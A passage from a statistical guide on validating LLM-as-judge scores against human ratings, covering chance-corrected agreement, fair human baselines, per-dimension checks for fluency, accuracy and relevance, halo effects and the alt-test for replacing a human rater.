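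Raw agreement can be high just because nearly every answer is the same. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, analysed human preferences between pairs of chatbot answers. The human raters were unanimous in 26 comparisons between Alpaca-13B and GPT-3.5, and they preferred GPT-3.5 in 24 of them. Claude 3 Sonnet, the judge, chose GPT-3.5 all 26 times, so it agreed with the raters 92% of the time. But Krippendorff's alpha was −0.02, because a program that always chose GPT-3.5 would have done just as well.

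A third measure, Randolph's kappa, gave 0.85 for the same 26 comparisons because it assumes that each label is equally likely by chance. Elangovan and colleagues consider it a better fit when the only question is which model wins, since the rare exceptions then hardly matter. Alpha is more informative for a rubric that has to find the few bad texts in a mostly good batch.

Chance correction can overshoot, though. Cohen's kappa is

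kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is the rate expected if both raters kept their own totals but assigned them at random. Takami, Tateisi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions*, had two raters mark language models' answers to Japanese school exam questions as right or wrong. On GPT-5's ten open-ended maths answers, the raters agreed 70% of the time and kappa was exactly 0.

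The published figures are possible only if one rater accepted all ten answers and the other accepted seven. Chance agreement is then 1.0 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.3 = 0.7, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. This happens whenever one rater accepts everything and the other doesn't. The same two raters also agreed on 70% of GPT-4o's maths answers, but kappa was 0.40 because they accepted only about half of those answers.

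A kappa of 0 here means that the ten answers, nearly all acceptable, provide no evidence that the two raters would reject the same ones. It doesn't show that the raters were guessing. A sample with more bad answers is needed to test whether they agree on which to reject.

The way repeated scores are combined can change the result. Elangovan and colleagues took SummEval summaries that all three experts had given the same relevance score and compared the experts' score with 20 runs of Claude 3 Sonnet. The Spearman correlation was 0.49 with the median of the runs and 0.60 with their mean, probably because the mean breaks ties that the median leaves in place.

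### A fair human benchmark

The natural benchmark for an automated judge is how well one person agrees with another. Many studies compare this benchmark to how well the judge agrees with the average of a panel, which is easier to agree with than a single person.

A judge can reach a high correlation more easily with the average of several people's scores than with one person's, as the earlier example of a rating panel shows. With a variance of 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for each person's error, two people's scores correlate at 0.67. A judge with the same error variance as a person also correlates at 0.67 with any one person, but at 0.76 with the average of three people and 0.80 with the average of 16. A judge with an error variance of 0.74, almost twice a person's, would still correlate at 0.67 with the three-person average and so appear to match the human benchmark of 0.67 between two people.

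In the management study, Ozturk Birim and colleagues make this unequal comparison. They compare the judge's correlation of 0.715 with the average of 16 managers to the mean correlation of 0.158 between pairs of managers, and conclude that the judge follows expert opinion more consistently than the experts follow one another. Standard formulas for averages give rough estimates for a like-for-like comparison. The judge's correlation with a single manager would be about 0.33, against 0.158 between managers. Or one manager's correlation with the average of the other 15 would be about 0.34, against 0.715 for the judge. Either way, the judge's correlation is still higher, but it is about twice the human one rather than four and a half times.

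*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* has a milder form of this problem. It compares each judge with the majority label of five experts and notes that the resulting kappas, 0.77 to 0.84, fall within the range for pairs of experts. A majority label is also easier to match than a single expert's label, so the judges may do somewhat worse than a typical expert and still fall within that range.

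A developer can make the comparison fair in two ways. One is to compare raters only in pairs, matching the judge with each person and the people with each other. The other is to hold out each person in turn and compare both that person and the judge with the average of the remaining people. Some formal tests of whether a judge can replace a human rater use this second method.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) shows that an unequal comparison can reverse a conclusion. Three people and five language models scored 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. For task quality, meaning whether an answer met checkable requirements, pairs of people correlated at 0.474. The models' average correlation with one person at a time was 0.418, so they agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. The models correlated at 0.519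 with the average of the three people, and comparing that figure with 0.474 would suggest the opposite.

### Agreement between judges

Developers sometimes check whether several LLM judges agree with one another instead of comparing their scores with human scores. Agreement alone can't show that the judges are measuring quality, because language models with similar training may miss the same problems.

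Mukherjee and colleagues therefore report three correlations side by side, all between individual raters. The last column below is calculated from their figures by dividing the judge-human correlation by the square root of the product of the other two, which is the standard correction for random error. A value of 1 would mean that the judges' shared view of the answers matched the people's shared view.

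| Dimension | Judge and judge | Human and human | Judge and human | Judge and human, corrected for random error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 0.83 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 0.58 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 0.67 |

On linguistic acceptability, the judges agreed with one another as well as the people did. But the correlation between judges and people was low even after the correction for random error, so the two groups were agreeing on different things. On a second benchmark, of health advice, judges choosing the better of two answers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.445 and with people at only 0.128. That benchmark pools its human raters, so it has no human-human figure for comparison.

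Averaging five judges didn't bring their agreement with people up to human level for linguistic acceptability or hallucinations. Each correlation is with the mean score of two people, with a third person held out for comparison. For linguistic acceptability, the average judge reached about 0.25, the five-judge average about 0.38, and the held-out person about 0.43. For hallucinations, the five-judge average reached about 0.41 and the held-out person about 0.44. This comparison favours the judges, because it sets an average of five against a single person. For task quality, averaging two judges was enough to exceed the held-out person's correlation.

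Mukherjee and colleagues extrapolate that no number of similar judges would reach the human level on the two more subjective dimensions, though the predicted shortfall for hallucinations is tiny. Mapping the judges' scores onto the human score distribution barely changed the correlations.

Judges agreed with one another more than with people in all eight languages, but the size of the gap varied: it was 0.227 in Bengali and 0.005 in Telugu. Task quality was the only dimension with checkable answers, so the result on it is weak evidence that judges do better on objective dimensions in general.

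### Texts on which people agree

An overall benchmark can hide a judge's mistakes when people disagree on many of the texts. As an extreme case, suppose two people mark texts as acceptable or unacceptable, and a program does the same by flipping a coin. If the program's answer is compared with that of one person chosen at random, it agrees half the time on any text. If the two people disagree on 20% of the texts, they agree on 80%, and the program looks bad at 50%. If they disagree on 60%, they agree on only 40%, and the program looks better than a human rater.

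Elangovan and colleagues showed this with simulated raters in 2024, then looked for the same effect in real data. They used the expert scores from SummEval and the labels from MNLI, for which five people judged whether one sentence in each pair follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The table groups the texts by how much people agreed. "Judge and human" compares the judge's most common label or median score over 20 runs with the human majority or median.

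| Texts | Share of texts | Alpha, human and human | Alpha, judge and human |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MNLI, Claude 3 Sonnet** | | | |
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| **SummEval relevance, Mistral Large 2** | | | |
| All | 100% | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| All three experts agreed | 14% | 1.00 | 0.43 |
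| Two of three agreed | 66% | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| All three differed | 19% | −0.09 | 0.32 |

Elangovan and colleagues conclude that judges appear to approximate the human majority only because of the texts on which people disagree. On MNLI, the judge looks slightly better than people over all the texts, at 0.72 against 0.70, but where people were unanimous it reached 0.83 against their 1.00. Pakull and colleagues' 2026 audit of German clinical summaries found a similar pattern, with judges diverging most from experts where the experts agreed.

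Comparing the judge with the human score of 1.00 is harsh, because the researchers selected only texts on which all five people agreed. A sixth person would not have agreed every time. The published agreement rates allow a fairer estimate. If one of the five people is held out at random, the other four agree on about 63% of the sentence pairs (the 58% with full agreement, plus a fifth of the 25% with one dissenter). The held-out person agrees with them on 58 of those 63 points, or 92%. The judge agrees with them on about 88%, so it was only slightly worse than a person. On SNLI, an older dataset of the same kind, the same calculation gives 91% for a person and 80% for the judge, a much larger gap.

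The low alpha of 0.43 on unanimous SummEval summaries also has more than one cause. Mistral's ranking of those summaries was closer to the experts', with a Spearman correlation of 0.71 compared with 0.54 overall, but its scores still didn't match theirs. On coherence, where Elangovan and colleagues charted the scores, Mistral gave no 1s and hardly any 5s, while more than 24% of the summaries had a median expert score of 5. Calibration might fix part of this mismatch.

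Splitting the texts by human agreement is still worthwhile, because the judge's errors are easiest to interpret on texts where the human raters agree. If three experts all gave a summary a 2 and the judge gave it a 5, human disagreement can't explain the gap. The developer needs at least two human scores per text, and preferably scores from another, held-out rater for comparison.

### Comparing distributions within groups of texts

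When people disagree for good reasons, a single correct score may not exist. A developer might then want to know whether the judge's scores vary as human scores do. Elangovan and colleagues propose the binned Jensen-Shannon divergence for this, as a supplement to other measures. It compares score distributions separately for each group of texts that people scored alike:

JS_b = Σ_r (|B_r| / n) × JS(P_r^h ‖ P_r^m).

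Here B_r is the bin of texts with a median human score of r, |B_r| is the number of texts in it, and n is the total number of texts. P_r^h and P_r^m are the distributions of all individual human scores and all judge scores in that bin. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence with base-2 logarithms, so JS_b runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. For preferences or other unordered labels, the bins use the most common human label instead of the median.

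The code published with the paper doesn't match this formula. It uses natural logarithms and takes the square root of each bin's divergence. On the paper's worked example of three texts, the code gives 0.39 and the formula about 0.25.

The bins make it possible to detect a shuffled judge. The table below shows the three invented judges from earlier, with identical, shuffled and reversed scores, and a fourth that ranks the texts correctly but scores each one a point too low, except that a 1 stays a 1. The shuffled judge's values are those expected in a large sample.

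| Judge | Overall Jensen-Shannon | Binned Jensen-Shannon | MAE | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical scores | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shuffled scores | 0 | 0.55 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Reversed scores | 0 | 0.60 | 1.6 | −1 |
| One point too low | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.97 |

The shuffled judge gives the same mix of scores to every bin. Among texts that people scored 5, only 10% get a 5 from the judge and 40% get a 3, so the two distributions in that bin are far apart. Errors in the other bins cancel these out in the overall comparison.

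The last row shows a serious weakness in the binned measure. A judge that ranks texts almost perfectly but scores them too low is rated worse than one whose scores are shuffled at random. Jensen-Shannon divergence ignores the order of the scores, so a 4 in a bin of 5s counts as a complete miss, just like a 1. With several human scores per text, the bins would overlap more and the effect would be weaker, but it wouldn't disappear. Using the Wasserstein distance within each bin would avoid the problem. With one human score per text, that distance is the MAE, which puts the low-scoring judge ahead of the shuffled one.

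Errors can also cancel within a bin. Suppose three people give one summary scores of 2, 3 and 3, and another summary scores of 3, 3 and 4. Both have a median of 3. If three runs of the judge give the first summary 3, 3 and 4 and the second 2, 3 and 3, the human and judge distributions in the bin match exactly, even though the judge scores the wrong summary higher. Rare but large errors are also easy to miss. In an example from Elangovan and colleagues, every person scores a text 1 and the judge scores it 4, which hardly changes the distribution of a large bin. They therefore recommend reporting agreement on the unanimous texts alongside the binned measure.

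### How much results vary

Essay scoring has the largest body of paired comparisons between language models and people. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025. It lists QWK values for 38 of them, ranging from 0.00 to 0.97, and Pearson or Spearman correlations for another 22, ranging from 0.05 to 0.91. Many of the QWK values fell below 0.70, a common minimum for automated essay scoring.

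Agreement sometimes varied almost as widely within a single study. One study's QWK varied from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, prompt and set of essays, and another's correlations varied from 0.05 to 0.83 between models. GPT-4 usually did better than GPT-3.5, and agreement tended to be higher with detailed rubrics, example essays and standard public datasets. Li and colleagues observed these patterns but did not test them. Most of the studies used models that are now old, so average agreement has probably risen since.

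Li and colleagues didn't calculate an overall average because the studies reported their results too differently. Some gave the full range over all their prompts and models, and others gave only the best value. A published QWK of 0.80 may therefore come from the best of a dozen prompts, tested on essays unlike the developer's own texts, so it is a poor substitute for a new double-scored sample.

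## Validating fluency, accuracy and relevance separately

A double-scored sample holds paired scores for every dimension. When each text's scores are added up, an error on one dimension can cancel an error on another, so comparing totals can be badly misleading, even though it is the quickest way to use the sample.

### Errors that cancel in a total

The invented scores below are for fluency, accuracy and relevance, in that order. The judge scores accuracy a point too high and fluency a point too low on every summary.

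| Summary | Human scores | Human total | Judge's scores | Judge's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 2, 4 | 11 | 4, 3, 4 | 11 |
| B | 4, 3, 3 | 10 | 3, 4, 3 | 10 |
| C | 5, 4, 5 | 14 | 4, 5, 5 | 14 |
| D | 5, 1, 3 | 9 | 4, 2, 3 | 9 |

The automated and human totals have an exact agreement of 100%, a correlation of 1 and an MAE of 0. On fluency and accuracy, exact agreement is 0% and the MAE is one point. Errors that offset each other across different texts are visible when the scores are paired by text, but these errors cancel within each text, so they don't show up even in a paired comparison of the totals.

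If the developer publishes every summary with an accuracy score of 3 or more, B and C qualify under the human scores, but A also qualifies under the judge's. On average, people scored fluency 2.25 points higher than accuracy, but the judge scored it only 0.25 points higher, so a developer with only the judge's scores might waste time improving fluency.

In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026), the open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B scored English learners' essays from 1 to 5 on three traits. It scored content 0.18 points too high, organisation 0.24 too low and language 0.50 too low. The average bias of −0.19 hides the fact that the content scores were too high.

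### Correlation created by pooling

Another shortcut is to pool the scores for all dimensions and calculate a single correlation. This correlation can be fairly high even if the judge can't tell one text from another.

Suppose the human raters and the judge both average 4.8 for fluency, 3.0 for accuracy and 4.0 for relevance. Within each dimension, both sets of scores have an SD of 0.5 and no relation to each other. The three averages have a variance of 0.542, which the human and judge scores share completely. The scores also vary within each dimension by 0.5² = 0.25, which they don't share at all. The pooled correlation is therefore

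0.542 / (0.542 + 0.25) = 0.68.

More generally, if the correlation within every dimension is r, the pooled correlation is (0.542 + 0.25r) / 0.792.

| Correlation within each dimension | Pooled correlation |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

Even a judge that ranks the texts backwards on every dimension gets a positive pooled correlation. The 0.68 reflects only that the judge and the human raters both score fluency higher than accuracy, which the developer probably knew already. A larger sample doesn't help, because the effect isn't due to chance. The developer should calculate the correlation separately for each dimension. If the developer needs a single figure, averaging the separate correlations avoids the problem.

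### Fluency, accuracy and relevance pose different problems

Current language models rarely write a clumsy sentence, so most generated text scores near the top for fluency. Suppose people give 85% of texts a 5, 12% a 4 and 3% a 3. A program that gives every text a 5 would have a total variation distance of 0.15 from the human scores and an MAE of 0.18 points. For the accuracy scores of the 100 summaries in the earlier example, the best program that gives every summary the same score has a distance of 0.65 and an MAE of 0.90. A close match on fluency is therefore much weaker evidence than an equally close match on accuracy, as Mistral's scores for the mostly consistent SummEval summaries showed.

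With these fluency scores, a sample of 100 texts contains only three below 4, too few to test whether the judge detects bad writing. A developer can add texts with deliberate faults, but should report their results separately because the added texts change the score distribution.

The choice of correlation also matters more when a dimension's scores are skewed. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, the judge's Pearson and Spearman correlations are 0.861 and 0.753 for fluency, and 0.884 and 0.855 for factuality. A few very disfluent outputs could explain the larger gap for fluency, because extreme scores affect Pearson correlation much more than Spearman, which uses only ranks.

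Human scores can show ceiling effects too. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) analysed the scores that three students of Korean language and literature gave to 24 essays by language models and six by school students. All 72 ratings of the models' essays reached the maximum for spelling, and 70 reached it for suitable register. These two of the 16 criteria accounted for 44.7% of the models' 18-point lead on a 100-point scale.

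The total also made the raters' agreement look stronger than it was. The ICC for the three raters' average was 0.821 for the total but 0.231 for natural Korean phrasing, on which the students' essays scored highest. A judge that matched these totals could still be useless for assessing phrasing, and this evidence suggests the human scores could be too. However, the sample is tiny, and the raters had helped write the rubric after learning which earlier essays came from models.

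Accuracy is harder to score because the rater has to check the text against a source. In the swimming pool summary at the start, nobody could spot the swapped digits without the article. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) therefore gives the faithfulness judge the data that the text should describe, but gives the fluency judge only the names in that data, so that it can recognise unusual ones. The fluency prompt in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) includes an instruction not to penalise false or unsupported claims. Human raters need the same material and instructions as the judge. Otherwise, the comparison partly measures differences in what each was given.

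Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026), in *Learning to Judge*, found that language models matched people's scores for clarity, fluency and engagement better than their scores for factuality. With human-written rubrics, correlations between model and human scores reached about 0.8 to 0.9 on two datasets of chatbot replies, but only about 0.5 on news summaries and less than 0.3 on biomedical summaries. The datasets differ in more than how much fact-checking they need, so the drop isn't due only to the dimension being scored. The models' coherence scores, for example, were close to human scores for dialogue but further away for summaries. A developer who has validated a coherence score on chatbot replies therefore has to validate it again on reports.

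Relevance depends on what the reader wants. In a summary of an article about a public pool closing, a swimmer needs the dates, while a taxpayer may care more about the cost. Two raters with different readers in mind can score the same summary differently without either being wrong. The relevance criterion should therefore name the reader and the purpose for both the human raters and the automated judge.

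Each dimension also needs its own human benchmark. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports higher correlations between judges and people on the dimensions where people agreed more with each other, such as completeness and helpfulness.

Even without comparison to human scores, a judge's scores can be less reliable on one dimension than on another. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, reliability for chatbot replies ranged from 0.70 to 0.87 on naturalness, coherence and engagingness, but only from 0.34 to 0.53 on understandability. A common minimum is 0.7. The low reliability on understandability could be another ceiling effect, since a judge has little to distinguish if nearly every reply is understandable.

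### Essay traits

The essay study by Kucia and colleagues shows how much a judge's results can differ between dimensions. It covers three public datasets: ASAP 2.0, with 24,728 essays by American school students and one overall score each; ELLIPSE, with 6,482 essays by English learners and six trait scores each; and DREsS, with 8,487 essays by English learners and three trait scores each. Five open-weight models scored the essays with two prompts, one containing the full rubric and the other only the trait names and the scale.

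Llama 3.1 70B did best on all three datasets. The table shows its results with the full rubric for the overall score and with the short prompt for the traits. The fourth column is an estimate from the published SDs and biases, which works because QWK follows the same formula as Lin's concordance coefficient. The last column gives the smallest sample that showed a bias, or a range where the dataset's two parts differed.

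| Trait | QWK | Bias | Estimated QWK with the bias removed | Essays needed to detect the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ASAP 2.0** | | | | |
| Overall | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.60 | 515–1,460 |
| **ELLIPSE** | | | | |
| Cohesion | 0.57 | −0.12 | 0.58 | 70–85 |
| Syntax | 0.41 | −0.48 | 0.54 | 10 |
| Vocabulary | 0.28 | −0.55 | 0.43 | 5–10 |
| Phraseology | 0.25 | −0.74 | 0.45 | 5 |
| Conventions | 0.22 | −1.05 | 0.52 | 5 |
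| Grammar | 0.20 | −1.04 | 0.49 | 5 |
| **DREsS** | | | | |
| Language | 0.46 | −0.50 | 0.56 | 10–20 |
| Organisation | 0.39 | −0.24 | 0.41 | 25–525 |
| Content | 0.39 | +0.18 | 0.40 | 95–100 |

The QWK of 0.60 for overall scores does not hold for individual traits. The model scored grammar and conventions (such as spelling and punctuation) about a point lower than people did on a five-point scale. Kucia and colleagues suggest that human raters forgive mistakes in form if the message is clear. They also note that their prompts gave no information about the writers, so the model may have scored learners by native-speaker standards.

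The judge's QWK is lowest on grammar and twice as high on content, but the fourth column suggests that most of the problem with grammar is a steady offset. Calibration can remove that offset, and the judge would then do better on grammar than on content. The content scores have little bias to remove because their errors go in both directions, so a developer would need a better judge or a clearer criterion to improve them.

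Kucia and colleagues tested how many essays they needed to detect a bias. They started with five essays and added five at a time, resampling 10,000 times at each size, until the 95% confidence interval for the average bias excluded zero. Across all combinations of model and prompt, the median was 5 essays for ELLIPSE and DREsS and 10 for ASAP 2.0, but one combination needed 1,460. Two combinations on DREsS never showed a significant bias.

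One of the two was Llama 3.1 70B's content score with the full rubric, on a set of 6,508 essays. Over the whole dataset, its bias with that prompt was 0.02 points, but QWK was 0.41 and only 12% of its scores matched the human scores exactly.

The smallest samples in the table are also too small to use for planning a study. Testing again after every five essays makes a false positive more likely, and intervals from resampling five essays tend to be too narrow. Measuring a bias also takes more essays than detecting one. Based on the published SDs, estimating the bias to within a quarter of a point would take about 25 essays for grammar and about 55 for content.

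Including the full rubric in the prompt didn't reliably help. It raised QWK for the overall score from 0.53 to 0.60, but lowered the average QWK across traits from 0.32 to 0.24 on ELLIPSE and from 0.41 to 0.39 on DREsS. Kucia and colleagues think that several long trait descriptions in one prompt may interfere with one another. A developer who adds detail to improve one dimension should therefore check the others again.

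A trait on which automated and human scores disagree in one set of essays may show some of the closest agreement in another. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (Wang, Makarova and colleagues, 2025) compared three language models with experienced English teachers on 141 literature reviews by graduate students writing in a second language. Both used nine criteria with ten-point scales. The models came closest to the teachers on choice of sources, citation, grammar and academic vocabulary. They were furthest from the teachers on the use of connectors, where their scores consistently differed by more than a point.

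Grammar may have caused less trouble here because the students were more advanced, or because the prompt described the writers and gave the models the same guidance as the teachers. The measure was also more lenient, since it counted scores within one point of each other as agreeing. That is easy to achieve on a ten-point scale when each side's scores stay close to their own average. People almost always agreed more with each other than with the models. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer judges may do better, but nothing suggests that they will do equally well on every trait.

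### The halo effect

A rater shows a halo effect when one overall impression drives the scores on every dimension. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the effect in human ratings in 1920. A judge with a strong halo effect might mark a summary as accurate because it reads well, a mistake that a separate accuracy score should prevent.

Comparing score distributions separately for each dimension can't reveal a halo effect, in which a judge's impression of one quality influences its scores for another. Suppose people score 100 texts for fluency and accuracy, and on each dimension half the texts get a 5 and half get a 3. The two qualities are unrelated, so each of the four score combinations occurs 25 times. An automated judge gives 50 texts a 5 on both dimensions and the other 50 a 3 on both. Its distribution matches the human one on each dimension. But if it based both scores entirely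 on fluency, its fluency scores would all match the human ones, while its accuracy scores would have zero correlation with the human accuracy scores.

The developer can detect this by calculating the correlation between fluency and accuracy separately for the human scores and the judge's scores. In this example, the correlation is 0 for the human scores and 1 for the judge's.

In real scores, some correlation between dimensions is genuine, because good writers often do well on several. Random errors weaken the correlation, and a judge may make fewer of them than a person does. If two qualities correlate at 0.6 and two-thirds of the variance in a person's scores reflects quality, that person's scores on the two dimensions will correlate at about 0.40. If 90% of the variance in a judge's scores reflects quality, the judge's scores will correlate at 0.54, even without any halo effect.

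The differences in early tests looked too large for that explanation alone. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, found that GPT-3.5's scores for four dimensions of SummEval mostly correlated with each other far more than the experts' scores did. Its scores for one dimension could correlate better with the experts' scores for another. Its written explanations also cited faults that belonged to other dimensions.

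Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, examined four judges on a benchmark of chatbot answers. Each judge gave its scores for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style together in a single response. For most pairs of criteria, the rank correlation between the scores, averaged over the judges, was above 0.93. The study has no correlations between human scores for comparison, and a stronger answer may well be better in several ways, but it is hard to believe that five such different qualities are nearly interchangeable.

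A halo effect can also make a judge's scores correlate with human scores on dimensions that it hardly assesses. Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, asked language models for an overall score for each of 140 learner essays, then compared it with human scores for separate aspects such as complexity and logic. The correlations were strong, and some were higher than when the models scored the aspect itself. A strong correlation on each dimension therefore isn't enough to show that a judge can tell the dimensions apart.

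Bannò and colleagues instead compare each writer's strengths and weaknesses with that writer's own average. The models identified weaknesses better than a single human rater on several aspects, while human raters were better at identifying strengths. A developer can adapt this method to generated text in three steps.

1. Subtract each dimension's average from its scores, separately for the human and the judge. Without this step, the pooling problem returns, because fluency would count as a strength of nearly every text.
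2. Subtract each text's average over the dimensions from what is left.
3. Correlate the human and judge results for each dimension.

If a judge's scores for each text are the same on every dimension, nothing remains after the second step and there are no profiles to compare.

It's less clear that judges have a stronger halo than people do. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) used a statistical model to predict each score from essay quality, judge severity and criterion difficulty, then measured how strongly the remaining errors correlated across criteria. At first, 12 judges scoring Brazilian exam essays seemed to have more halo than trained raters scoring American ones (0.26 against 0.15). Sunkavalli then had the judges score the same kind of American essays on the same traits as the raters.

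| Essay set | Judges' median halo | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| ASAP set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The result reversed, and no judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected human rater on either set. Sunkavalli treats the question as open, partly because the second comparison wasn't in the original plan. The human raters' halo estimates also depended heavily on whether the statistical model included the judges, so halo figures from different studies aren't comparable.

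Correlations between dimensions in human scores are an imperfect standard. *Plausibility as Failure*, a 2025 study of people evaluating answers from language models, found that its evaluators merged several criteria into a few intuitive judgements and sometimes rewarded fluency and length that let errors pass unnoticed. If human raters and the automated judge both give higher accuracy scores to better-written text, their scores will agree because of this shared bias.

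The simplest remedy is to score each dimension in a separate call to the model. When Sunkavalli tested this with six cheaper judges, the halo shrank for five of them and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls for its main results for the same reason. Wang and colleagues also found slightly better agreement with people when each criterion had its own prompt. Separate calls can change the scores themselves, however, so a developer who switches to them has to validate again. Feuer and colleagues found very different raw scores when their judges rated one criterion at a time, though the ranking of the chatbots stayed the same.

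A more direct test is to edit a text so that only one quality changes. Hu and colleagues designed 18 kinds of edit, such as adding spelling mistakes, swapping sentences or contradicting a fact, and had people check their effects. Contradicting a fact should lower the accuracy score without changing the fluency score. Even GPT-4 confused different qualities with one another on this test.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit preserves the quality being judged and change it when a small edit alters that quality. The paper also shows that agreement with existing labels alone isn't enough to validate a judge, because a program that read only surface features reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons.

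### When the rubric's wording predicts the verdict

When a rubric divides quality into many yes-or-no criteria, a judge's verdicts can be partly predictable before it has seen a text. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, had the small model Qwen2.5-7B judge answers to health questions against criteria written by clinicians. They then trained a classifier to predict its verdicts from the wording of each criterion, without the question or the answer. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on passes and fails, was between 0.80 and 0.88 for answers from four models, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The classifier also beat chance on a second benchmark, which used research questions.

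The judge gave a fail more often on longer criteria and on those with words such as "not" and "fails". This doesn't prove the judge ignored the answers. A criterion that requires the exact starting dose of a drug is harder to meet than one that requires a polite tone, so even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the criteria alone.

Bagaria and colleagues therefore tested whether the judge's verdict changed when it should. They used another small model to write pairs of answers, one meant to satisfy the criterion and the other to violate it. The judge passed the first and failed the second in only 37.7% of 493 pairs, and did the opposite in 17.8%. When they kept the answer but reversed the criterion's meaning, the verdict changed as it should in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. Difficult criteria alone don't easily explain these results,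 though some pairs may have been faulty despite a manual check, and a much stronger judge would probably do better.

Predictable verdicts can make a comparison of distributions look good on every criterion. Suppose people pass 90% of answers on politeness and 20% on the correct dose. A program that never reads the answers could pass 90% at random on politeness and 20% at random on dose. Its pass rates would match the human ones, and it would agree with people on 82% of the politeness verdicts and 68% of the dose verdicts. Cohen's kappa is 0 for each criterion because this agreement is no better than chance, but pooling the two criteria raises kappa to 0.49.

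## Statistical tests for replacing a human rater

A developer who has measured agreement separately for fluency, accuracy and relevance still has to decide whether it is high enough. No fixed threshold works for every task, because people agree closely on some texts and hardly at all on others. Replacement tests avoid a threshold by checking whether the judge is at least as good as one more human rater doing the same job.

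Most replacement tests are non-inferiority tests. The developer chooses a margin, which is the largest shortfall acceptable given how much cheaper the judge is. The test assumes that the judge falls short of a human rater by at least that margin, and the judge passes only if the scores provide strong evidence against this assumption. An equivalence test also has an upper limit, so a judge can fail if its agreement with the human scores is above that limit.

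Suppose people agree with one another at 0.60, and the developer will accept a loss of 0.05. If we treat the human figure as exact, the judge passes when the lower confidence limit for its agreement with people is above 0.55. A judge that agrees with people at 0.62 would pass with a lower limit of 0.57 but fail with one of 0.53. Small samples have wide confidence intervals, so a developer who collects too few scores will usually see the judge fail.

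### The alt-test

Calderon and colleagues published the alternative annotator test, or alt-test, in 2025. Mistral-v3 passed it on SummEval's consistency scores. The test requires at least three raters, each of whom has scored at least 30 texts that other raters also scored.

1. Leave out one rater.
2. For each text, measure how far the judge's score is from the remaining raters' scores, and how far the left-out rater's score is from them. For numerical scores, the distance is the root mean squared difference.
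3. Calculate the share of texts on which the judge is at least as close as the left-out rater, and the share on which the rater is at least as close as the judge. A tie counts for both.
4. Use a one-sided paired t-test to check whether the judge's share is greater than the rater's share minus the margin.
5. Repeat for every rater, then correct the p-values for multiple tests. Each significant result is a win for the judge.
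6. Pass the judge if it wins against at least half the raters.

The margin represents the money and effort that using the judge saves. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters such as students, and 0.1 for crowd workers.

In an invented example, three raters (A, B and C) and a judge score 100 summaries for accuracy. The next table shows five of the summaries with A left out.

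| Summary | A | B | C | Judge | Judge's distance from B and C | A's distance from B and C | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Judge |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.71 | Tie |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1.58 | 0.71 | A |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Judge |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | Tie |

Of these five summaries, the judge is at least as close as A on four, and A is at least as close as the judge on three. Suppose all 100 summaries give the following counts.

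| Left-out rater | Judge closer | Rater closer | Tie | Judge's share | Rater's share | p, margin 0.2 | p, margin 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 20 | 55 | 80% | 75% | 0.0002 | 0.014 |
| B | 20 | 25 | 55 | 75% | 80% | 0.014 | 0.23 |
| C | 15 | 32 | 53 | 68% | 85% | 0.33 | 0.85 |

For A, the rater's share minus the judge's share is −0.05, with a standard error of 0.067. With a margin of 0.2, t = (−0.05 − 0.2) / 0.067 = −3.7, which gives a p-value of 0.0002.

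Calderon and colleagues correct for multiple tests with the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, which keeps the expected share of false wins to 5%. The developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th of m with

(i / m) × 0.05 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m).

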